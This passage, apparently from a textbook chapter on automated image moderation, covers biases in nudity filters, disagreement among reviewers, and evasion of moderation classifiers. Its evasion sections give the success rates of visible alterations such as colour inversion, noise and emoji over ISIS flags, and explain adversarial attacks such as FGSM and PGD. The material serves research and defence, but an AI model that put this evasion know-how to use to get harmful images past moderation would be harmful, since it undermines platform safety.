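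ProKDA's training supplies background that the earlier models lacked. For each training meme, software searches Wikipedia for relevant facts, such as what the Holocaust was. The model first learns to explain what the words convey, what the picture conveys and how the two work together. It then learns to give a yes-or-no answer, and finally gets extra training on the memes it was least sure about. Learning the background first raised accuracy by 6.3 points without the extra training and by 3.1 points with it. Making the same model write an explanation before each answer lowered accuracy to 72.0%, from 75.6% when it learned to give only the label.

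General-purpose models do less well without such training. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested leading models on 354 memes from another dataset, HarMeme, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78.8% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested four vision-language models. The much older GPT-4o mini had the best F1 score for hateful memes, 0.62, and the model with the lowest recall missed roughly 70% of them. Stronger models have come out since both tests.

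A high score on Hateful Memes is good evidence that a model can combine a picture with its caption. It doesn't show whether the model can take account of facts outside the meme, because neither the models nor the people in the test receive information about who posted it or for whom. A joke shared among members of a group would have the same label if a stranger sent it to one of them.

### Medical pictures

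Clear nudity was among the easier things to detect in the 2021 ranking by Shenkman and colleagues. That makes it a useful test of context, since many of the errors that remain have little to do with eyesight. A decision about a nude can go wrong in three ways:

- In a failure to perceive, the model mistakes one thing for another, such as a doughnut for a body part.
- In a failure to interpret, the model correctly detects a breast, but the system cannot tell a health campaign from pornography.
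- In a disagreement among people, reviewers who know all the facts still give the picture different labels.

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture made up of eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* recounts that a classifier trained to find nudity in photographs detected and removed the post automatically. The picture did contain nudity, but the rules allowed nudity for medical and educational purposes. This was clearly a failure to interpret the picture, because Facebook's systems had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top left. Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board had taken up the case and the October awareness campaign had ended.

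The missing context in this case was text, which software can read. The Board recommended better detection of words printed on images, and Instagram introduced an improved system in July 2021. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, over 30 days in early 2023 the change sent human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the company would previously have removed. This supports the reply that platforms can add words to the input. However, reviewers may still have removed some of those posts, so the figure is not a count of errors avoided.

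Context is harder to recover when it lies in a private conversation. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes two fathers, one in San Francisco and one in Houston, who photographed their sons' genital infections in February 2021. A paediatrician had asked the Houston father for the photographs. The San Francisco father wanted to track the problem, and a nurse then asked for photographs for a doctor to review. Both fathers' phones copied the photographs to Google's servers, where an AI tool designed to recognise previously unseen images of child abuse flagged them. Google closed both accounts and reported the fathers, and the police investigated and cleared them.

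Human review did not prevent the error. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* quotes a follow-up article by the same newspaper, which reports that moderators looked at the flagged images and judged that they broke Google's rules. Google's head of child safety operations said the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the San Francisco father's photographs. She also cited a video, found in his Google account, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. The father thought it was probably a family moment he had wanted to record. Google stood by its decisions, and neither father got his account back.

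The journalist who reported the story saw the San Francisco photographs and called the decision to flag them understandable, because they were explicit and only the context made them innocent. In Houston, the father's messages with the paediatrician provided the context, and a detective quickly cleared him after reading them. Reviewers who look for a visible rash are still judging from the image alone. Human review of difficult cases therefore helps only if the reviewers can find out why somebody took the picture.

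Finding out the context can be intrusive. The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in the father's Google account, including his searches, location history and messages. EFF, a digital rights organisation that opposes this kind of scanning, blames both the algorithm and the employees who reviewed its results. It suspects there are many more such cases, but two cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

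### Nudity in art

Art is a less clear test, because some of the difference between an artistic nude and pornography is visible. Riccio and colleagues also ran their three CNN filters on 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online collection of mostly older art. Yahoo's model flagged 35.8% of these, NudeNet 8.0% and Bumble's model 7.4%. All three had flagged a larger share of the 143 censored contemporary artworks, perhaps because two-thirds of those were photographs or photorealistic drawings.

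The researchers then trained the filters further on WikiArt nudes and pornography. On new pictures from those two sources, all three filters became more than 95% accurate. The censored artworks were another matter. The table gives the share of them that each filter correctly left alone:

| Filter | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Yahoo's model | 52.1% | 57.9% |
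| Bumble's model | 78.5% | 57.9% |

Riccio and colleagues conclude that visual information might not be enough to separate these works from pornography. Their next experiment suggests that visual information is more useful than the CNNs' results imply. They used CLIP to compare each picture with ten phrases, five for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity", and five for art, such as "Nude Portraiture". They then labelled the picture according to the phrases nearest to it. This method left 84.7% of the censored artworks and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes unflagged, and it flagged 82.8% of the pornography.

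The researchers call this approach multimodal because it uses text, but the ten phrases are the same for every picture. CLIP receives no caption, artist's name or gallery page, so a given picture always gets the same answer. The improvement must therefore come from better use of what is visible, perhaps pose, lighting and composition. CLIP did better than Bumble's model on both art and pornography, but it missed more pornography than NudeNet or Yahoo's model, which caught about 95%.

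Artistic style also had an effect. All three CNNs flagged the same 81 WikiArt nudes, which included 11 of the collection's 53 works by Zinaida Serebriakova but only three of its 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. A filter trained mostly on photographs might well treat some painters' nudes as more photographic than others', but the study did not test this explanation.

Better image recognition cannot settle every case, because people define pornography partly by its purpose. The Oxford dictionary's definition, which Riccio and colleagues quote, requires an intention to stimulate "erotic rather than aesthetic feelings". Some philosophers hold that nothing can be both art and pornography, while others accept a grey area, and some artists deliberately work in it. The researchers take a side in this dispute by counting every flagged artwork as an error.

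ELLIS Alicante's *Art Censorship on Social Media* lists ancient Roman statues and paintings by Rubens among the works Facebook has blocked. Such censorship can seriously affect artists. In Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver's *Exposed or Erased* (2024), 14 artists who had been censored online described the professional, financial and emotional consequences.

### False alarms on women and men

Nudity filters also raise false alarms on pictures that contain no nudity, and they do so more often for women. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three filters on two collections of photographs that they treated as entirely safe. One was COCO and the other was Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), which Google collected automatically from the web. The researchers used pictures in which everyone appeared to be of the same gender, 7,648 of women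 and 15,086 of men. The figures are the shares that each filter wrongly flagged:

| Filter | Women, GCC | Men, GCC | Women, COCO | Men, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (Inception-v3) | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| LAION's classifier, based on CLIP | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter, based on CLIP | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

The CNN's error rates were low, but on GCC it wrongly flagged photographs of women about six times as often as photographs of men. At those rates, a platform that received a million safe photographs of each would wrongly flag about 12,500 of women and 2,100 of men. LAION's classifier, which uses the newer CLIP features, had a far larger gap. Stable Diffusion's filter also uses CLIP but had almost no gap on COCO, so CLIP alone does not explain the difference.

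Part of the gap may come from differences in what the photographs show. Leu and colleagues did not match the pictures of women and men for clothing or pose, and the pictures from the web were harder for all three filters. But they found that most of the women the filters had flagged were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera.

The researchers also looked for the parts of each picture that raised the score. For the two filters based on CLIP, they hid random areas and measured how the score changed. With LAION's classifier, the areas that raised the score were around the face in almost every flagged picture. In one picture it was a woman's face, although a man with much more bare skin stood beside her. This looks like a shortcut, which the filter could have learned if women's faces were more common in its pornographic training pictures than in the safe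 ones. Confirming that would require checking the training pictures.

Stable Diffusion's filter made a different kind of mistake by failing to recognise what was in the picture. It flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts, while neither of the other filters flagged pictures that showed only food.

Results for other groups are less certain. All three filters flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin, but the study used about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. The CNN wrongly flagged 1.07% of pictures of children and 0.37% of pictures of adults, and many of the flagged children were babies without clothes or in nappies. The study did not measure how much real pornography each filter missed, partly because collecting it raises ethical problems, so a filter with few false alarms, such as Bumble's, may simply be permissive.

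Commercial services have behaved similarly. For The Guardian's *There Is No Standard* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. One photograph, from the US National Cancer Institute, showed how to examine a breast. Microsoft's tool classified it as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence, Amazon's labelled it explicit nudity, and Google's gave it the highest score for being "racy", or sexually suggestive.

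The most informative test used photos of one of the journalists, a man. Microsoft's tool gave him a raciness score below 22% when he was bare-chested in long trousers. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, which covered more of his skin, and was 99% when the bra was merely next to him. The tool was evidently responding to the bra, although the test used only a few photos of one man.

The journalists also posted two photographs on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. One showed two women in underwear and the other two men in underwear, with raciness scores of 96% and 14% respectively. In an hour, eight people saw the photograph of the women and 655 saw the one of the men. The journalists suspected that LinkedIn had limited the reach of the women's photograph, but one pair of posts cannot rule out other causes. The investigation did not publish an overall error rate. Microsoft's chief responsible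 AI officer replied that the company's initial results did not suggest disproportionately more false alarms for women.

### When people disagree about the right label

Measuring how often a classifier is wrong about "racy" pictures requires an agreed label for each picture, and there may not be one. Abeba Birhane, a researcher who studies large image datasets, told the newspaper that raciness, unlike a table, has no "single uncontested definition" and differs between cultures. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that straight men had labelled many of the training pictures, and that they might see a man exercising as fit and a woman exercising as racy. If so, a model that reproduced their labels perfectly would score well on test pictures they had labelled but still seem biased to other people.

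Clear definitions reduce disagreement but don't remove it. Kiela and colleagues gave their annotators four hours of training and three practice rounds, but their agreement on hatefulness was only 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is complete agreement. Experts reviewed the most disputed memes, and the researchers discarded any that the experts also disagreed on. A platform has to decide about such memes too, so it is likely to face more disputed cases than the test includes.

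Disagreement limits a model's score in much the same way as missing context does. Suppose that 60% of trained reviewers would remove a certain picture and 40% would keep it, even with every relevant fact in front of them. A model that always removes the picture will agree with a randomly chosen reviewer 60% of the time, and no model can do better. Two randomly chosen reviewers will agree with each other even less often:

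0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Captions and account data can reduce the errors in the example of the 100 posts, but they cannot help here because the reviewers already have them. Somebody has to choose whose judgement counts or write a more precise rule.

Sometimes the rules conflict. In the breast cancer case, Facebook's Community Standards allowed the post, while Instagram's shorter guidelines prohibited nudity and did not mention breast cancer awareness. The Oversight Board found that users could not know which text took precedence. A reviewer who followed Instagram's guidelines would have wrongly labelled the picture a violation, and a classifier trained on that label would have learned the same error.

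A platform can find out which kind of failure it has by showing the same pictures to reviewers twice, first alone and then with the caption, the account and the stated purpose. If the reviewers agree on a picture from the pixels alone and the model gets it wrong, better training may fix the error. If they agree only once they have the other facts, the system needs those facts. If they still disagree, the platform has to clarify its rule. The Oversight Board has recommended that Facebook continuously check a representative sample of its automated removals, which would provide pictures for this test. The platform would also need a sample of posts it left up, since removals contain no missed violations.

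## Images visibly altered to avoid detection

The errors described so far can happen by accident, but some uploaders try to cause them. The simplest method is a visible alteration, such as noise, blur, rotation or a sticker, which people notice but which leaves the image recognisable to them. Someone advertising a pornographic website on a platform that bans pornography doesn't mind if the picture looks grainy, as long as viewers can still tell what it shows and the classifier's score stays below the threshold.

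Altering an image while keeping it recognisable is much easier than hiding the alteration. Most research on deceiving image models concerns adversarial examples, which carry a computed change that is usually too small for people to notice. To go unnoticed, a change can alter each pixel only slightly. A sticker can replace a tenth of the pixels, and rotating a picture changes nearly all of them, yet people still recognise what it shows. An uploader who doesn't need to hide the alteration therefore has far more changes to choose from and needs no knowledge of the filter.

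Advertisers can alter a pornographic advert only so far, because it has to stay attractive and viewers have to be able to read its web address or scan its code. Some explicit content therefore has to remain fairly clear, and a detector can look for it.

### Altered adverts on Tieba and Weibo

For *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues searched for such adverts on two Chinese platforms that prohibit explicit pictures, the forum site Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo. Between March and August 2018 they collected 4,042,698 images from popular forums and from comments on widely followed accounts. They used their detector, Malèna, to pick out pictures that contained explicit content together with text or a QR code. They then ran these through four existing services and counted only those that at least one service had failed to flag.

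That left 4,353 images, about one in 930. The researchers sorted the alterations into seven kinds:

| Alteration | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, such as random specks | 2,130 | 49% |
| Occlusion, such as a sticker over a sensitive area | 1,517 | 35% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 25% |
| Blur | 829 | 19% |
| Colour change, such as conversion to greyscale | 160 | 4% |
| Texture, such as a brick pattern laid over the picture | 132 | 3% |
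| Transparency, usually with another picture showing through | 46 | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many uploaders combined alterations, and 816 images had at least three kinds. Those 816 account for at least 2,448 of the table's 5,897 entries, which leaves at most 3,449 for the other 3,537 images. At least 88 images therefore had none of the seven alterations, so a few probably got past a service unaltered.

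None of the four services flagged even half of the images:

| Service | Images flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo's Open NSFW | 1,728 | 39.7% |
| Baidu's image censor | 1,546 | 35.5% |
| Google Cloud Vision | 1,310 | 30.1% |
| Clarifai | 1,242 | 28.5% |

All four services missed the same 35.6% of the images. A platform that ran all four and acted on any flag would have caught the other 64.4%, well above the best single service's rate, but it would also have had the false alarms of all four.

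These rates probably make the services look worse than they were. The collection includes only images that at least one service failed to flag, so any altered advert that all four flagged is missing from the totals. With another 4,353 such adverts, Yahoo's model would have flagged 6,081 of 8,706 images, or 70%. The paper does not report how many there were. The collection also lacks adverts that Malèna missed, and including those could make the services look worse.

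The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. One campaign to promote sexual apps contributed 1,238 variants of a single picture, 28% of the collection, so a service that did badly on that picture would have a low detection rate overall. But platforms could also use this repetition to find the adverts. When Yuan and colleagues compared only the explicit regions, 3,981 of the 4,353 images shared material with at least one other. A platform that fingerprinted those regions might catch variants that differ too much to be matched as whole pictures.

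Platforms can act on accounts as well as images. By 30 August 2018 Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted the adverts. On Weibo, 399 of the 472 accounts were still live.

The practice may be much rarer outside China. In a smaller search of 80,000 images from popular tweets, Yuan and colleagues found only six altered adverts, about one in 13,000. They attribute the difference to China's stricter rules, which give advertisers more reason to hide explicit content.

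The researchers also looked for computed adversarial examples, meaning clean-looking pictures that had got past all four services, and found none. To check that Malèna could detect such pictures, they made 200 to deceive Yahoo's model. All 200 got past it, but Malèna flagged 196. The advertisers of 2018 apparently relied on ordinary alterations.

### What the alterations do to edges

To test whether the alterations caused the misses, Yuan and colleagues changed 250 unaltered explicit pictures in five ways, at four strengths each, and ran the results through Google's service and Yahoo's model. The adverts alone could not settle this because every one in the collection had already escaped detection by a service. Scores fell for all five kinds of change. Google's service was less affected than Yahoo's model by blur and transparency, but more affected by noise. Both gave higher scores to pictures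 tinted red than to pictures tinted other colours, which suggests that both relied partly on skin colour.

The effect on Yahoo's model begins in its first layer, which responds mostly to edges. The vertical-edge filter from the worked example of Open NSFW subtracts the left column of a three-by-three patch from the right column. Here is its response to four patches with invented brightness values:

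```
sharp edge    blurred edge    flat area    flat area with a speck

 2  2  8        2  4  6        2  2  2        2  2  2
 2  2  8        2  4  6        2  2  2        2  2 14
 2  2  8        2  4  6        2  2  2        2  2  2

   18             12              0              12
```

Blur lowers the response to the real edge from 18 to 12, and a single bright speck raises the response of a flat area from 0 to 12. The next layer therefore receives the same number for the blurred outline of a body as for a speck on a plain wall, and only the surrounding responses distinguish the two.

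The other alterations disrupt visual cues in different ways. A texture adds false edges, much as noise does, and transparency lowers the contrast of real edges. A sticker hides some edges and adds its own outline. Rotation keeps edges sharp but turns them to angles that may have been rare in training. Converting a picture to greyscale keeps most edges but removes skin colour.

Yuan and colleagues compared the 64 feature maps from the first layer of Yahoo's model before and after each alteration, and concluded that the alterations had seriously degraded the maps. They present the maps as pictures and do not measure the damage numerically. The comparison makes this degradation a plausible explanation for the model's misses, but does not show how many of them it accounts for.

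### Repairing the picture first

Software can undo some alterations to a picture before it reaches the network. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, demonstrated both the effect of noise and this remedy on the service's public website in April 2017. They added noise to each of 100 ImageNet pictures until none of the service's labels fitted the original, and succeeded with all 100. The top label for a teapot became "Biology" and that for an aeroplane became "Bird", although people could still recognise both objects. With enough noise, the service also stopped detecting faces in portraits and could not read the text in a sample picture.

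The researchers then applied a noise filter. For specks, the filter replaces damaged pixels with a weighted average of their neighbours. In the example above, the speck of 14 would become 2, and the false edge would disappear. The service gave the repaired pictures mostly the same labels as the originals.

The researchers kept adding noise until they succeeded, which makes their 100% success rate less surprising. They tested general labels, not the service's ratings for adult or violent content, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the service misses violations. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) did test moderation services in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, and reported that ordinary image processing defeated detectors on five cloud platforms almost every time.

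*Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) notes that Google's service had since become more robust to altered pictures but still mislabelled rotated ones. Correcting the rotation before labelling restored most of the original labels, with similar confidence.

The repair has to fit the alteration. Smoothing removes specks, but it would further weaken the edges in a blurred picture, and no filter can recover what a sticker covers. A platform that doesn't know how a picture was altered could score several repaired copies and act on the highest score. But a single false alarm would then be enough to flag the picture, as with the frames of a video, and checking the original and three copies would take about four times as much computation as checking the original alone.

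### Looking at each person separately

Malèna leaves the picture as it is and concentrates on the places where explicit content is likely to be. It works in four steps:

1. Software looks for text or a QR code and discards pictures that have neither.
2. Mask R-CNN, the instance segmentation model described earlier, finds each person in the picture and traces an outline.
3. A ResNet-50 receives a crop of each person, with the outline as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, and scores the crop.
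4. If any crop counts as explicit, Malèna flags the whole picture.

Background noise has little effect on such a detector, because the crop excludes most of the background and the outline marks the rest as irrelevant. The detector flags a picture if it finds even one clear explicit figure, so an uploader has to disguise every one. In a network that averages its feature maps over the whole picture, heavy noise elsewhere could outweigh a single clear figure.

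Yuan and colleagues tested Malèna on 250 altered adverts and 250 other images. It flagged 233 images, of which 212 were altered adverts, so its precision was 91% and its recall 85%. The 21 false alarms were eight pictures of women, six of comic books, four of athletes and three of hands or feet. It missed 38 adverts, 26 of them because its first step, text detection, found no text. A general nudity filter could skip text detection, but it would then have to examine many more pictures.

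The choice of harmless training pictures made a large difference. The ResNet-50 learned what explicit content looks like from 85,000 pictures taken from pornographic websites, and the researchers compared three sets of harmless pictures to train it against. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC in the Hateful Memes competition, and guessing would give 0.5:

| Harmless training pictures | AUC |
|---|---|
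| 50,000 of celebrities | 0.64 |
| The same, plus 17,000 of women in casual clothes | 0.72 |
| All of these, plus 20,000 of athletes and 15,000 of single body parts or items of clothing | 0.94 |

Most women in the celebrity pictures wore revealing or shiny clothes, so the first model's training pictures included few examples of everyday clothing. Until the researchers added athletes and body parts, they also included few harmless pictures with large areas of bare skin, so skin alone would have been a useful shortcut. The model's design stayed the same, so the gain must have come from the data. These results support the earlier suggestion about wrestlers, that developers should include pictures with a lot of bare skin as harmless examples.

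A precision of 91% would not carry over to ordinary uploads, because half of the test images were altered adverts. On Tieba and Weibo roughly one image in 1,000 was. Suppose that a detector with Malèna's recall flagged 1% of harmless pictures:

```
per million uploads

altered adverts flagged       85% of 1,000      =    850
harmless pictures flagged      1% of 999,000    =  9,990
precision                     850 / 10,840      =  about 8%
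```

The detector would still be useful for selecting pictures for human review, but not for deleting them automatically. Malèna was also slow, taking 2.3 seconds per picture on one consumer graphics card, though much of its work could run in parallel. Its developers concede that someone who knew the design could defeat it, and they present it mainly as a tool for measuring the problem.

### Commercial services in 2026

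In *Old Tricks, New Models* (July 2026), Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues tested whether current moderation services withstand the same kinds of alteration. They sent about 600,000 queries to three services: Amazon's Rekognition, Google's SafeSearch (part of Cloud Vision) and OpenAI's omni-moderation. They used seven alterations (two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise and three colour changes), which they chose without knowing how the services work.

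All three services received the same 1,000 pornographic pictures from a research dataset. The success measure counts only pictures that a service flagged in their original form:

success rate = flagged originals whose altered version passes / all flagged originals

This separates the effect of the alteration from errors the service would have made anyway. It also avoids the selection effect in the study of Tieba and Weibo. These are the results for the colour changes:

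| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals flagged, out of 1,000 | 962 | 985 | 912 |
| Passed after colour inversion | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Passed after conversion to greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Passed after colour channels were swapped | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |

Colour inversion, which produces a photographic negative, got 423 of the 962 flagged pictures past Amazon's service. Greyscale, which removes all colour, got only 17 through, so the loss of skin colour is probably not the whole reason. A negative also swaps light and dark. In the edge example above, this would turn a response of 18 into −18, which a ReLU then sets to zero. A network normally has other filters for edges in the opposite direction, but it may have learned to combine them only in the patterns that ordinary photographs produce. If this guess is right, adding negatives to the training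 pictures should help, and so should scoring an inverted copy of each upload.

Rates near 1% may be weak evidence about the effect of colour, because some flagged pictures score only just above a threshold and even a tiny change could alter their label. In tests by Shifman and Weiss, a one-pixel shift changed the label for a few per cent of pictures.

Enough noise or blur destroys a picture. To compare alterations fairly, Alecci and colleagues scored each altered picture on its structural similarity to the original, with identical pictures scoring 1. For each original, they used the strongest version they had made that scored above a set limit. With the limit at 0.6, adding random black and white specks got 45.53% of flagged pictures past Amazon's service, 31.68% past Google's and 30.37% past OpenAI's. The score only approximates human judgement, so viewers might not find every such picture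 legible.

The researchers ran a wider test on OpenAI's service alone, because it is free to use. Before any alteration, the service flagged 91.2% of the pornography, 23.4% of the pictures from UnsafeBench and 11.5% of the memes from the Hateful Memes set. Inverting the colours got 8.11% of the flagged pornography past it, compared with 34.66% of the flagged UnsafeBench pictures and 21.47% of the flagged memes. The pornography probably scored far above the threshold, while more of the other flagged pictures were so close to it that a small drop in score could get them through.

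The 21.47% result for memes does not measure how well OpenAI's service detects hateful memes, because the service checks images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but checks only text for hate. A meme that passed after alteration had therefore been flagged for something other than hate. Within UnsafeBench, pictures of self-harm passed most often and pictures of violence least often.

In a final test, the researchers increased noise or blur step by step and recorded when OpenAI's service first passed each pornographic picture. At some strength, one kind of noise got every flagged picture through, and one kind of blur got 85.96% through. The altered pictures did not have to stay similar to the originals, so some may have become unrecognisable to people too, making them useless to an evader. The results under a similarity limit are better evidence of what an evader could achieve.

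The results also depend on how a customer uses each service. The researchers counted any moderation label from Amazon as a flag, and from Google any category rated "likely" or higher. Stricter or looser rules would have put different pictures near the threshold. The study also tested the services alone, while a platform may add matching, account checks and human reviewers. But each test used only one alteration, and some of the advertisers on Tieba and Weibo had combined three or more.

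The study cannot show whether newer designs are more robust than CNNs. OpenAI describes its service as built on GPT-4o, a large model that accepts images and text, but Amazon and Google have not disclosed enough about theirs for a comparison. Comparing Google's results with those from 2018 would also be misleading because of the selection effect in the earlier study.

### Propaganda with the emblem hidden

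Platforms often look for extremist propaganda by matching uploads against known files, so an evader may need to change the fingerprint used for matching as well as the score a classifier gives the picture. *Extremists are Seeping Back into the Mainstream* (McDonald, 2022) describes supporters of Islamic State (ISIS) who cropped or scribbled on pictures of its flag, or covered part of them with emojis or the logos of news organisations. More than half of the pro-ISIS accounts McDonald identified at the start of a nine-month study were still active at the end. The accounts also used other methods, such as misspelled words and links to other sites, so this figure does not measure how well altering pictures worked.

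Ayad (2020), in *The Propaganda Pipeline*, followed one Facebook network for 87 days and found 288 pro-ISIS accounts in and around it. Some of the material was official ISIS video with the group's symbols blurred or with the branding of France 24, Russia Today or the BBC laid over it. These light edits appeared to stop Facebook from matching the videos to known files. But Facebook said that its own counter-terrorism procedures had removed 250 of the 288 accounts and that 30 had stayed up undetected.

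Jihadist supporters still use this method on TikTok. *The TikTok Caliphate* (Karo, Divon and Hallinan, 2026) lists the distortion of sensitive visuals among five techniques they use there. In *Coordinating Through Chaos*, Ayad (2026) reports finding an ISIS video on Facebook with its branding blurred and more than 77,000 views. He also found videos with the branding in full view, including two with more than 8,000 and 5,200 views. The blur may therefore have made no difference to whether the first video stayed up. Facebook could test this by running the original and blurred versions through its own systems, a comparison similar to the one Alecci and colleagues made with pornography.

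A platform can catch more edited copies by accepting looser matches. Suppose a perceptual hash has 128 bits and adding a news logo changes 20 of them. A platform that accepts up to 10 differences will miss the copy, but raising the limit to 25 will catch it. However, news organisations show short clips of ISIS videos in their reports, under their own logos. McDonald warns that filters loosened to catch copies disguised with news logos are more likely to remove genuine news as well. A frame of propaganda with a false BBC logo may look almost the same as a frame from a BBC report, and a moderator may have to check who posted it to tell them apart.

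## Adversarial examples: small computed changes, and defences against them

Unlike a blurred advert, which is visibly altered, an adversarial example looks to viewers like the original photograph. A nudity filter may still give it a low score.

### The attacker's problem

During training, software adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as a maximisation problem with a limit on the size of the change:

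```
maximise     loss(θ, x + δ, y)
subject to   |δᵢ| ≤ ε   for every input i
```

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the picture, y for its correct label and δ for the change. Each input is one of a pixel's three colour values, so a 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 inputs. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually give the bound ε as a fraction of that range. With a bound of 8/255, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

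This kind of limit, called an L∞ bound, applies to each value separately. An L2 bound limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it permits either a large change to a few values or a tiny change to all of them.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly after changes of a stated kind and size. Strictly, an image should count only if no permitted change causes an error, but nobody can check every change. Even if each of the 150,528 values can only stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible pictures has about 71,800 digits. Researchers therefore run strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack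 may succeed where the known ones failed.

### Following the gradient

The calculation that tells a developer how to change each weight can also be run for the inputs. It then gives the gradient, which states for each colour value whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, moves every value by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss:

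δ = ε × sign(gradient)

Only the sign of the gradient matters, because every value has the same limit and there is no reason to change it by less. The method needs a single gradient calculation. On MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, it made one neural network mislabel 89.4% of the test pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The limit was a quarter of the brightness range, which makes the changes visible but leaves the digits easy to read. For a photograph, a change of a single brightness step was enough to alter the label given by GoogLeNet, a well-known CNN.

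A gradient describes the slope only at the starting point, and the slope changes as the picture does. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

next picture = clip(current picture + α × sign(gradient))

The clip operation moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge. If a value starts at 100 and may change by at most 8, a step of 2 from 107 would take it to 109, and clipping sets it to 108.

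PGD could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs produced different altered pictures with very similar losses, and the researchers concluded that other gradient-based methods were unlikely to do much better. PGD has been a standard test ever since.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples by the large number of inputs. Take the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose that it has 150,528 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, that every weight has a size of 0.01, and that each input changes by 1/255. The effect on the score depends on whether the changes all push the same way:

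```
every change aligned with its weight    150,528 × 0.01 / 255    =  5.90
random signs (standard deviation)      √150,528 × 0.01 / 255    =  0.015
```

A classifier of this kind turns its score *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + *e*^−*s*), so a score of 2.94 gives 95%. If aligned changes lowered the score by 5.90, to −2.96, the probability would fall to about 5%. A typical random change of the same size would leave the probability at about 95%. Both changes alter each value in the picture by one brightness step, which nobody would see.

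This explains why a network can withstand camera noise and still fail on a much fainter computed change. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave almost no protection, because networks trained this way still mislabelled 86% to 90% of the pictures altered by the fast gradient sign method. Training on the altered pictures reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

A deep network built from ReLUs is linear in pieces. It acts as a single weighted sum as long as the same ReLUs output zero, and the weights change when one of them switches on or off. The argument from linearity therefore applies directly only if a small change to the picture stays within one piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from a picture to its adversarial version crossed into other pieces, and into more of them than a path in a random direction did. This is good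 evidence against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. It is weaker evidence against the claim that many small effects add up, because they can still do so when the weights change along the path.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The linear account doesn't explain why the weights respond to such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that faint patterns in ordinary photographs help predict the label, so a network learns to use them whether or not people can see them. On this account, an attacker changes these patterns and leaves the visible ones in place.

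Their main experiment used pictures that seem to have the wrong labels:

1. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and chose another class, say "cat".
2. They made a small computed change so that an ordinary network labelled the picture "cat". To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They stored the picture with the label "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures only, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

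If the computed changes were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which consists of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and on a simplified version of ImageNet:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
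| Altered pictures, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If every dog is labelled "cat" during training, a network that learns what dogs look like will call them cats in the test. The network in the last row was trained on labels switched in this way, yet it got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs right, where guessing would get 10%, so it must have learned from the faint patterns.

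Not every adversarial example works this way. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with similar results (62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10), then looked for changes that exploit a quirk of one particular network. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether each change also affected the copies' predictions. If it hardly did, they counted it as a "bug":

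| Largest change per value | Share of successful attacks that were bugs |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

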